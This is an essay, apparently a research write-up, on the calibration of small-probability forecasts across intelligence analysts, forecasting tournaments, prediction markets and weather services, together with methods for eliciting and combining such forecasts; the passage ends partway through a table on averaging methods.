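The forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their main fault was excessive caution. Events judged unlikely happened less often than forecast, and events judged likely happened more often. Multiplying the log-odds of each forecast by 2.2 brought the forecasts closest to the observed frequencies and reduced the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

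The correction turns a forecast of 10% into about 0.8%. This is only a rough estimate of how often the 10% events happened, because Mandel and Barnes fitted one curve to all nine probability levels. They suggest that this intelligence unit could replace 10% with 0% and 25% with 10%, but warn other organisations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. Replacing 10% with 0% is risky for rare events, even in this unit, because a reader may take 0% to mean that the event cannot happen.

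The scale may have created much of the apparent caution at the low end. One analyst wrote that two countries were "very unlikely" to decide on an offensive war within six months, which counted as 10%. If she believed the chance was 1%, she could not say so, because the only lower number was zero. Tetlock's experts had a similar gap in their scale but seem to have chosen zero too often.

Mandel and Barnes think accountability explains part of the difference. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to their managers and to officials who may act on them, while Tetlock's experts knew nobody would single out their mistakes. The analysts were more cautious about important issues, which fits this explanation. They were also more cautious about difficult ones, which makes it less likely that easy questions explain the result. A follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic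 Intelligence*, again found good calibration with too much caution, this time in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words, which the researchers translated into probabilities.

Both studies left out forecasts whose outcomes couldn't be coded clearly. In the first, this removed about a fifth of the numerical forecasts. Counting those cases as partly right or wrong raised the average Brier score only from 0.074 to 0.090, but the exclusions could matter more for rare events. For example, if four of 500 events forecast at 10% clearly happened, the rate would be 0.8%. Adding ten ambiguous cases and counting them all as having happened would raise it to 2.7%.

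### Public forecasting platforms

Anyone can build a scored record on public forecasting platforms, but few of the questions there can test forecasts of small probabilities. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021), a paper by the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, compared superforecasters with users of its public site, Good Judgment Open, on 108 questions over six years. Even if all 108 had been about independent, unlikely events and none had happened, the rule of three would only have supported the claim that such events happen less than 2.8% of the time.

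Metaculus now accepts forecasts as low as 0.1%, but checking accuracy at that level would take thousands of them. By mid-2023 it had resolved only 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, so the 10,497 forecasts that 2,052 people had made on them could be checked against only 64 outcomes. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, which used Metaculus and PredictionBook, notes that few scored forecasts in the public record cover more than about a year ahead.

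Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, both publish calibration charts, and the results also depend on when a site samples the forecasts. Suppose a ceasefire question stands at 40% for most of its life, falls to 1% on the last day, and resolves no. A chart that uses the closing price counts this as a successful 1% forecast, even though it was easy to make with so little time left. A fair test of small probabilities would use forecasts from well before the deadline.

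### Long shots in betting markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents roughly corresponds to a 5% chance. Betting markets have long had a favourite-longshot bias, in which people lose a larger share of their stakes, on average, on unlikely winners than on favourites.

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, measured this bias in American horse racing. Always betting on the favourite would have lost about 5.5% of the money staked, while betting only on horses at 100 to 1 or longer would have lost about 61%. At exactly 100 to 1, a loss of 61% means the horse wins about once in 260 races. Snowberg and Wolfers tested whether the bias arises because bettors enjoy long shots or because they misjudge the chances, and the prices of more complicated bets fitted misjudgment better.

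Newer markets also overprice unlikely events. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, analysed more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. For a contract priced at 5 cents, a 60% loss would mean the event happens about 2% of the time. Becker (2026), in *The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets*, examined 72.1 million Kalshi trades and found that people who accepted an existing offer at one cent won only 0.43% of the time.

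The evidence from Polymarket, a rival that runs on cryptocurrency, is more favourable. Reichenbach and Walther (2025), in *Exploring Decentralized Prediction Markets*, found that its prices closely matched how often events happened and had no general longshot bias, although traders bought "Yes" too often. A popular claim that Polymarket is about 90% accurate a month ahead does not apply to rare events, because the analysis behind it, by the data scientist Alex McCullough, excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90%.

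A prediction market price can be too high even when every trader judges the probability correctly. Suppose everybody knows that an event has a 0.1% chance of happening within a year. To bet against it, a trader buys a "No" contract, which pays a dollar at the end of the year if the event hasn't happened. If she could earn 4% on her money elsewhere, she won't pay more than 96.1 cents for "No", so the price of "Yes" could stay as high as 3.9 cents. For an event with a 1% chance, the limit is 4.8 cents. The two prices could therefore differ by less than a cent even though one event is ten times as likely as the other.

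This problem shrinks when a contract pays out soon. With one week to go, the limit for the 0.1% event is about 0.2 cents. Exchanges can also reduce the problem by paying interest on money in open positions, as Kalshi began to do in 2024.

Minimum prices and fees also affect buyers' losses. If a contract can't trade below one cent, a buyer who pays that for a 0.1% chance loses 90% of her money on average. This limit could explain much of Becker's result for one-cent contracts, but contracts at 5 or 8 cents are well above the minimum. Polymarket lets prices near 0 and 100 cents move in steps of a tenth of a cent. Kalshi's standard fee on a large order is at most about 7% of the purchase price. That is far too little to explain a 60% loss, so misjudgment or a taste for long shots probably explains part of it.

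The errors in these records run in both directions:

| Record | Total size | Low level | How often those events happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | 82,361 forecasts | "Little or no chance" | 15% |
| Good Judgment Project | 494,552 forecasts | 0% | about 16% |
| Good Judgment Project | 494,552 forecasts | 5% | about 10% |
| Canadian analysts | 1,514 forecasts | 10% | about 0.8%, from a fitted curve |
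| Kalshi, buyers who accepted an offer | 72.1 million trades | 1 cent | 0.43% |

The Good Judgment Project's figures come from forecasts at 100% and 95%, and treat every question as if it had two outcomes. No single correction would work for all of these groups. Raising every small probability because Tetlock's experts were overconfident would make the Canadian forecasts and the Kalshi prices less accurate.

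### Rain and tornadoes

Weather forecasters have the best record. When the American meteorologists whom Murphy and Winkler studied in 1977 gave rain a low probability, such as 5% or 10%, it rained about that often. Moore and colleagues use these meteorologists as their standard of good calibration.

Tornadoes are a harder test than rain because they are rarer. The US Storm Prediction Center issues a daily map showing the probability of a tornado within 25 miles of any point. Forecasters draw the areas themselves, with help from computer models. The lowest levels are 2%, 5% and 10%, and forecasters leave areas below 2% blank.

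Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, scored eight years of same-day forecast maps. The tornado forecasts were less skilful than those for severe wind or hail, but they were still more accurate than simply forecasting the long-run average for each place and season. Nearly all tornado probabilities are small, so forecasters could hardly have done this without telling small probabilities apart when choosing between a blank area, 2% and 10%.

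A forecast can beat the long-run average even if its numbers are somewhat too high or too low, so beating it doesn't mean that exactly 2% of the places in a 2% area see a tornado nearby. The maps also contain less evidence than their size suggests, because a single storm system can produce tornadoes in several states or in none of them. But forecasters issue a new map every day, so after several years they can learn from many separate weather systems.

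### When people can learn to judge probabilities

Bolger and Wright (1994) tried to explain why some experts judge probabilities well and others badly. As Wright and colleagues describe this account, a skilled person can give valid probabilities if the task allows her to learn, she knows both the subject and the rules of probability, and the question lets her express what she believes. They call the first condition learnability. It depends above all on whether she finds out what happened, but also on how complicated the information is and how closely events follow a pattern that a person could model.

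Weather forecasters meet all of these conditions. They have plenty of data and the output of statistical models, they write down probabilities every day, and they soon learn whether they were right. People who rely on the forecasts also complain or suggest improvements. Wright and colleagues cite Murphy and Brown, who found that for some kinds of weather, forecasters were more accurate than the statistical methods available in the 1980s.

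Experience isn't enough to make people well calibrated if they ignore the outcomes. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet Wagenaar and Keren found them no better calibrated than other people about how often certain hands come up. The dealers probably had no reason to keep track, since their job was to deal. A tornado forecaster, by contrast, will pay attention when a tornado occurs in an area they gave a 2% chance.

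Feedback can also mislead when a forecast changes what happens. In an example from Einhorn, a busy waiter guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. They leave small tips, and he concludes that he is a good judge of people. A warning of war can have the opposite effect. If an analyst gives an invasion a 10% chance and her government responds by sending troops, that response may prevent the invasion, and she never learns whether 10% was right. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because preparing for a tornado doesn't stop it.

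The same account explains why even good political forecasters may be poor judges of very small probabilities. They get feedback, but it is almost always that the unlikely event didn't happen, whether its chance was 1% or 0.1%. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project received frequent scores, but they learned from them mostly about questions with middling probabilities.

Wright and colleagues say that without feedback, an analyst can only make sure that a person's probabilities are consistent with one another, and they acknowledge that this achieves little. In two of Wright's own studies, people whose probabilities were more consistent were no better calibrated. Breaking a complex event into parts, asking for the probability of each and multiplying them did not help either. These results cast some doubt on the event trees that Goodwin and Wright recommend for rare events, although the studies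 used everyday forecasts and not engineering data.

Expertise in a subject doesn't make up for missing feedback either. Wright and colleagues reviewed nine studies that compared how experts and the public judged the risks of hazards, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

The lowest probability at which a human record clearly shows good calibration is therefore about 5%, for rain. Tornado forecasters make useful distinctions down to 2%, with daily feedback and help from computer models. At 1%, the closest test is Kalshi's one-cent contracts, and buyers who accepted that price paid more than twice what the results justified. None of these records can show whether anyone is calibrated at 0.1%.

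## Whether forecasters expect too much change or too little

Nobody can check a single 1% forecast of a war, but an analyst can correct for forecasters' errors if they usually fall in one direction. She would lower the forecast if forecasters tend to expect too much change and raise it if they tend to expect too little. The evidence on which way they err is mixed, and the choice of questions can make forecasters look biased when they aren't.

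### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The study by Tetlock and colleagues cited earlier on nuclear war is one of the few tests that cover decades. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and also asked whether certain borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Four participants in 1988 and 11 in 1997 were experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 were experts on border disputes.

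Tetlock and colleagues measured bias by subtracting the share of events that happened from the average forecast. The last three columns give the result in percentage points, so a plus sign means that forecasts were too high:

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | All forecasters | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 | 2% | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Proliferation | 10 | 10% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
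| Proliferation | 25 | 12% | +6 | +4 | +6 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | −3 | −4 | −3 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | −3 | −4 | −3 |

Overall, forecasters overestimated proliferation and underestimated border changes. Proliferation experts overestimated less than other forecasters did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected experts to exaggerate the dangers they studied. When proliferation experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters. Border experts were no more accurate than anyone else.

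These biases are small, and not all are statistically clear. The article calls the border error significant only for the five-year forecasts, but its table gives a 25-year confidence interval of 1 to 5 points too low, which also excludes zero.

A few events also had a large effect on the results. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and those tests account for three of the four ten-year proliferation questions that resolved "yes". (Pakistan counts twice because Tetlock asked about it in both years.) Without the tests, one question in 42 would have resolved "yes", and the ten-year forecasts would have been about seven points too high. On the border questions, if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had all seceded, the share of changes over 25 years would have been 30% instead of 23%, and the forecasts would have been more than ten points too low instead of three.

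Another problem is that participants could answer only in steps of 0.1. When some complained that they couldn't express small probabilities, Tetlock told them to round down to zero if the chance was closer to zero than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. If that share also holds for the border questions, and each zero stood for a belief of 4%, people's average belief about borders was up to 2.6 percentage points higher than their average answer. That would explain most of the underestimate, although people who rounded 6% or 8% up to 10% would offset some of this difference. The same correction would increase the overestimate of proliferation.

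Despite these problems, the forecasts were informative. Over all three periods, proliferation experts had an average Brier score of 0.03, while someone who always predicted no change would have scored 0.08. On borders, experts scored 0.10 and others 0.09, against 0.15 for predicting no change. The exception was proliferation over five years, where predicting no change did as well as the experts and better than everyone else.

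### Adding up yearly risks

A forecaster can also get a long-range risk wrong by miscalculating. If a war has the same chance f each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

For a yearly risk of 1%, this gives the 63.4% over a century mentioned earlier.

Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts that people may use instead. Some add up the yearly chances, which gives too high a figure because it counts a century with two wars twice. Others average them, and so give the whole century the same chance as a single year.

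| Yearly chance | Correct chance over a century | By adding | By averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1% | 0.01% |

When the yearly risk is small, adding the yearly risks gives almost the right long-range estimate, while averaging them gives one that is too low by a factor of nearly 100. These shortcuts can therefore make long-range estimates for rare events far too low, but hardly ever much too high.

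The people in the study did better than this. Tetlock and colleagues took each person's five-year forecast and calculated the 10- and 25-year forecasts that should follow from it. People's actual answers differed from these correct values by an average of 8 percentage points, and from the values produced by adding the five-year probabilities together by 10. But most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised their forecasts too little for the longer periods. Proliferation experts came closest to the correct values.

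The answer scale makes lower forecasts harder to interpret. A forecaster who believed that an event had a 4% chance over five years had to write zero, and the formula then gives zero for every longer period. But a 4% chance over five years implies about 18% over 25 years, which she would have written as 0.2, so her answers would look inconsistent even though her beliefs were consistent.

The 1997 participants also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat. On average, proliferation experts put the chance at 5% over ten years and 40% over a century, which matches a steady 5% per decade. The other participants gave 13% and 42%, although a steady 13% per decade comes to 75% over a century. This comparison is rough, because group averages needn't fit a steady rate even if each member's forecasts do, and a person may reasonably expect the risk to fall. Still, the two groups nearly agreed about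 the century but differed by a factor of 2.6 about the first decade.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the experts got better scores. But the lack of nuclear use doesn't prove the risk was low. Tetlock and colleagues point out that if the chance had been 5% a year, the world would still have had about a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without nuclear use in combat.

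### A tendency to say yes

Jeffrey Friedman, who led the rounding study, found stronger evidence that people overestimate the chance of whatever a question asks about. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that statements were true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

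For 280 questions, Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. For example, half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average estimates should add up to 100%, or slightly less to allow for a tie. They added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. Choosing too many false statements can't explain the excess, because every false statement had a true opposite.

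Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with claims presented to them. He thinks this may help explain why foreign policy analysts overestimate the chance of changes to the status quo. But this tendency should make people expect too much change only when they are asked whether a change will happen. If they are asked whether a government will survive, it should make them overestimate stability.

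Considering several explanations at once may help. In 2002 US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman argues that the analysts could have counteracted the tendency by judging how likely each use was instead of concentrating on nuclear weapons.

The officials were also overconfident, so their low estimates were too low. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Lowering the 10% estimates to correct for the officials' tendency to say "yes" too often would therefore have made those estimates less accurate.

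A rough calculation separates overconfidence from the tendency to say "yes". The officials' estimates were 33 points too high at 90% and 22 points too low at 10%. Overconfidence alone would produce equal errors at both ends, so it accounts for about 27.5 points, the average of the two. The tendency to say "yes" adds 5.5 points to the error at 90% and subtracts 5.5 from the error at 10%. This agrees well with the paired questions, where a total of 110% means the average answer was five points too high.

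Some officials answered in words instead of numbers. When they said a statement had a "remote chance" of being true, it was true 12% of the time. US intelligence guidance now uses "remote" only for chances up to 5%.

Applying these corrections to rare events would be a mistake. Friedman advises officials to treat the chance of anything they consider unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. That may be sensible for his questions, since half the statements in a set of opposites are true. But an analyst who raised her annual forecast of a coup from 10% to 40% in each of 150 countries would be predicting 60 coups a year. In the Canadian intelligence reports, events forecast at 10% happened less than 1% of the time.

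The officials were also answering a quick survey and would presumably take more care over a real decision. Some of them first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. This improved their average Brier score to 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, almost entirely by making their answers less extreme. They would still have done better by answering 50% every time.

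Friedman also collected 2,546 forecasts on questions such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The overconfidence and the tendency to say "yes" looked stronger in these forecasts than in judgments about facts, but he warns that the forecasting questions may simply have been harder.

### How the choice of questions can look like bias

To check whether users of a forecasting site or prediction market expect too much change or too little, an analyst has to compare their average forecast with the share of questions that resolved "yes". The fact that most questions resolved "no" doesn't show that users expect too much change. If an exchange lists ten candidates for one office as ten yes-or-no contracts, for example, nine will resolve "no" whatever the traders believe.

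Even this comparison can mislead if question writers and forecasters follow the same news. Suppose that 100 disputed borders each have a 5% chance of changing, but news reports make half of them seem more likely to change. A forecaster gives those 50 borders an 8% chance and the others 2%, so her average over all 100 is correct. She will seem to expect too much change, by three percentage points, if a question writer asks only about the borders in the news, and too little, by the same amount, if he asks only about the others.

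The number of easy questions also affects the size of the apparent bias. Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions that were neither trivial nor impossible, so they looked for changes that happen in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji and asked about those that had a weapons programme, had once had one or could plausibly start one. If they had asked about all 200 or so countries, and forecasters had correctly given the omitted ones no chance, the 25-year overestimate would have shrunk from six points to about 0.6, even though the forecasters' beliefs about countries such as North Korea and Pakistan would have been the same.

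Friedman's paired questions avoid this problem when measuring the tendency to say "yes", but they can't show whether people expect too much change in the world as a whole. That would take a random sample of all the questions that matter, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to define such a set. They suggest that people with opposing views take turns choosing questions they expect the other side to get wrong, so that the biases in their choices roughly offset.

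### AI and climate questions in the XPT

In the XPT, the 2022 tournament on long-range dangers, the same people expected too little change in one field and too much in another. Superforecasters and experts spent four months making and discussing forecasts in four stages. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. An invitation to take part, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said there would be questions about the next three years, the next ten, and thirty years or more.

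Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither superforecasters nor experts changed the other group's views much in the discussions. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that supported their existing views when there was little risk that events would soon embarrass them. If so, errors on short-range questions may be a poor guide to errors on long-range ones.

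By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred. Three were scores on standard language model tests, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

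| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If an event with a forecast of 2.3% happens, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since about one in 43 such events should happen. The four results together are stronger evidence. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But they probably share a cause, the rapid improvement of AI models, so the experts' real advantage is much smaller, perhaps closer to the two- to fourfold difference on each question.

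Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about these two climate technologies. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate.

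Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a simple rule that always predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

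Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, so the results can't show whose estimates to trust. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if it doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

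### Obstacles and trends

Forecasters seem to expect too much change when it would require overcoming long-standing obstacles. To become a declared nuclear power, a country has to build and test a bomb and risk sanctions or an attack. One participant in 1997 reasoned that many states could build a bomb but were deterred by powerful forces, and worried mainly about South Asia and North Korea, where nationalism outweighed the threat of sanctions. Cheap hydrogen and carbon capture also can't spread until somebody pays for large plants.

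People seem to expect too little change when it is already happening or could happen in many ways. A company can raise the best score on an AI test within months by releasing a better model. In Tetlock's study, a border could change through secession, war or negotiation, and a forced change could count even if few countries recognised it.

This explanation is tentative because it rests on a few cases and nobody tested it in advance. Many borders had also been stable for years, so someone sorting the questions in 1997 could easily have expected forecasters to overestimate border changes too.

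A forecaster's low probability may need to be raised or lowered depending on why it is low. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to a coup next month in a country that has had none for fifty years. She is relying on a long period of stability, and the tendency to say "yes" makes her estimate more likely to be too high than too low. If she gives a 1% chance that an AI system will pass a test next year, when scores on that test have been rising quickly, she is assuming that progress will almost stop, and her estimate is more likely to be too low.

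## Ways of asking that bring out small differences

Correcting a forecast afterwards requires knowing which way it is likely to be wrong. A better question might improve the forecast from the start, but only if it does more than lower the answer. If a forecaster gives 3% to events with a 1% chance and 2% to events with a 0.1% chance, a scale that divides all her answers by ten makes them smaller but no easier to tell apart.

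### Response scales

On a 10 cm line running from 0% to 100%, 1% is 1 mm from the 0% end and 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from it. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same length. If the same 10 cm line runs logarithmically from 1 in 100,000 to 100%, then 0.1% and 1% are 2 cm apart, and people are unlikely to mark one when they mean the other.

Plain lines have other faults. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes doctors who had to mark probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus on a line labelled only with 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt that the line gave them very little guidance, and when they put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them to look neat. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* notes that a slider may make low answers hard to give, especially on a phone.

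In 2000 Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues combined the two kinds of scale by drawing a magnifying glass over the lower end of an ordinary line. The magnifying glass spread the range from 0% to 1% over a logarithmic scale. They tested it on 207 people, who estimated the chances of six events. The median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on an ordinary line and 1 in 100,000 with the magnifier, while answers about common events, such as catching a cold, stayed the same.

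But the magnifier did not improve the order of people's answers. Participants also ranked the six events directly, and their rankings agreed about as well with their answers on the magnifier scale as with those on the ordinary lines. Six events, some of them common, are a weak test of whether people can order rare ones. Still, the result suggests that the magnifier mainly let people give smaller numbers.

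The magnifier scale may also have encouraged people to give lower estimates. In *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005) found that students who had no figures to go on gave lower estimates with the magnifier for both likely and unlikely events. The 222 patients with high blood pressure also gave lower estimates of their own chances of a heart attack or stroke when they used it. If the scale makes such patients feel safer, it could harm them.

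One solution is to show the magnifier only to people who have first answered between 0% and 1%. *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer, 2011) used this method in a survey about swine flu. Fewer people ended up at 0%, and the revised answers predicted people's attitudes and reported behaviour better than the original ones. This is the best evidence that the extra detail carries information, but it does not show that the answers matched the true risk.

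A larger experiment provides only limited evidence about small probabilities. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to answer by filling in a blank, clicking on a line, or clicking on a line with a magnifier that opened wherever they clicked. Both lines reduced the number of answers at 0%, 50% and 100%, and the answers seemed to correlate slightly better with people's health and behaviour. But the answers with decimals had a correlation of 1.00 with the same answers rounded to whole percentages. Large differences, such as that between 10% and 60%, dominate both this kind of correlation and the Brier score, so neither would change much if every 0.1% became 0%.

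A simpler remedy is to ask for the order of magnitude first. Stan Pinsent proposed this in a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023). The forecaster would say whether a probability lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrow it down. This makes her think first about the choice between 1% and 0.1%. Pinsent also suggested that "1 in X" answers might be more natural, but in the test of the magnifier, the "1 in X" scale did worse than the others on every measure.

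Pinsent offered no test of the order-of-magnitude question. People tend to start by giving each listed option an equal share of the probability, so the number of tiny ranges on the list can affect their answers. Logarithmic scales have a similar problem. The midpoint of a scale that runs down to 1 in 10,000 is 1%, and the midpoint of one that runs down to 1 in a million is 0.1%, so someone who has no idea and marks the middle will give an answer ten times lower on the second scale.

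### Rounding near the ends

Even on an ordinary percentage scale, many people already try to be more precise about unlikely events. *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) examines answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey, between 2002 and 2014. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. For example, a person might round to 40% or 50% for one event but answer 2% or 3% for a less likely one. These habits were quite stable from one wave of the survey to the next.

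Giustinelli and colleagues replace each answer with a range based on how that person tends to round, so the same 0% can mean different things from different people. If someone uses only multiples of five for unlikely events, her 0% could stand for any belief up to 2.5%, including both 0.1% and 1%. If she often answers 1%, 2% or 3%, her 0% probably means less than 0.5%, which would exclude 1%.

The method needs many answers from the same person. An earlier version, *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018), lists between 22 and 38 probability questions in each wave. It also counts everything from 0% to 24% as the lower tail, so the finding that people are more precise there is weak evidence about their precision below 1%. Analyzing rounding can show which answers are too coarse to use, but it can't recover a distinction between 0.1% and 0.01% from a scale of whole percentages.

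### Comparison with known risks

The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris suggest asking forecasters whether an event is more or less likely than a reference risk, such as being struck by lightning, instead of asking for a number. With five references at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in 100,000, three well-chosen comparisons are enough to find the right factor of ten.

There is good reason to expect comparisons to help. Comparisons with familiar risks made people sensitive to how dangerous a chemical plant was, and Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people were much better at saying which of two causes of death was more common than at estimating how much more common it was. But even when one cause was ten times as common as the other, about a quarter of the students chose the wrong one, so a forecaster's answer to a single comparison is weak evidence.

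The forecaster and the analyst also have to understand the references the same way. Tornadoes killed about 1 in 2.3 million Americans a year at the time of that study, but one group of students gave an average estimate of about 1 in 300,000. If one of those students had said an event was about as likely as dying in a tornado, an analyst who used the true figure would have recorded a probability nearly eight times lower than the student meant.

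Telling the forecaster how common the reference is would remove that misunderstanding, but the figure may then anchor the estimate. In the same study, students first received an accurate reference figure, yet which figure they received changed their estimates for botulism more than fourfold. An analyst can measure this effect by giving different forecasters different references. If forecasters given more common references make higher estimates, she should not rely on the exact numbers.

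Forecasters can answer Pinsent's order-of-magnitude question without knowing anything about lightning. An older method uses lotteries as the reference. The expert chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and the analyst changes the lottery until the expert has no preference. The doctors in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* often found these choices very hard to imagine, because they involved rare or unethical situations. The method was also far too slow for the several thousand probabilities they had to estimate. Asking them to picture 100 patients with particular characteristics worked no better, since the cancer in question is rare in the Netherlands.

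### Breaking an event into steps

Decomposition, the method behind event trees, replaces one small probability with several larger ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a version called conditional trees, which also let other people see which step they disagree about.

Suppose a war would require a naval clash, then a mobilisation, then a breakdown of talks and finally an attack. A forecaster gives each step a 20% chance if the previous ones have happened. Multiplying the four gives 0.16%, but the result is very sensitive to errors:

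| The true chances of the steps | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| All four are 20% | 0.16% |
| One is 30%, the others 20% | 0.24% |
| Two are 30% and two are 10% | 0.09% |
| All four are 30% | 0.81% |
| All four are 10% | 0.01% |
| Each is 20% overall, but they share a cause | 8.2% |

An error of ten percentage points is small by the standards of a forecasting tournament, but a forecaster who makes it in the same direction at every step will get an answer that is five times too low or sixteen times too high. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so it helps to have different people judge the steps.

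Dependence between the steps can cause a larger error. In the last row, there is a 20% chance that a hostile government takes power. Each step has an 80% chance if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each step therefore has a 20% chance overall, but the four usually happen together or not at all. The forecaster would get the right answer if she judged each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. If she instead gives the overall chance of each step, her answer will be about fifty times too low.

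Decomposition also only partly removes compression, and it can make a forecast too low even when the forecaster's direct judgments of rare events tend to be too high. In the log-odds model with a slope of 0.5 and an anchor of 30%, a forecaster who judges a 0.01% event directly will say 0.65%, which is 65 times too high. If the event consists of four steps with a 10% chance each, she will give each step 18%, and her total will be about 0.1%, or ten times too high. But if each step has a 50% chance, she will give each about 40%, and her total will be about 2.5% when the true chance is 6.25%.

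The tree also covers only the routes to war that the analyst drew, so the warning from Ord and colleagues about flawed arguments applies here. A result of 0.16% means little if there is a 5% chance that the analyst missed an easier route.

There is little evidence that decomposition makes forecasts more accurate, and decomposition did not help in Wright's studies. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees from May 2022 to October 2023, but used them to generate questions about risks from AI.

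Sometimes forecasters need to be asked separately about different sizes of an event. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the institute's post, pointed out that the XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, which means losing 99.99994% of the population. He guessed that many forecasters had been thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%, and suggested asking about intermediate levels. A forecaster who had to estimate how likely a 99% loss was to become a 99.99994% loss might notice that she had treated the two as the same event.

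### Combining several forecasts

If four people give an event chances of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the combined forecast depends heavily on the averaging method. One method, the geometric mean of odds, averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 2.8% | 0.55% | 0.32% |
| Highest raised to 20% | 5.3% | 0.55% | 0.40% |
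| Lowest cut to 0.0001% | 2.8% | 0.55% | 0.10% |
| Lowest cut to 0% | 2.8% | 0.55% | 0% |

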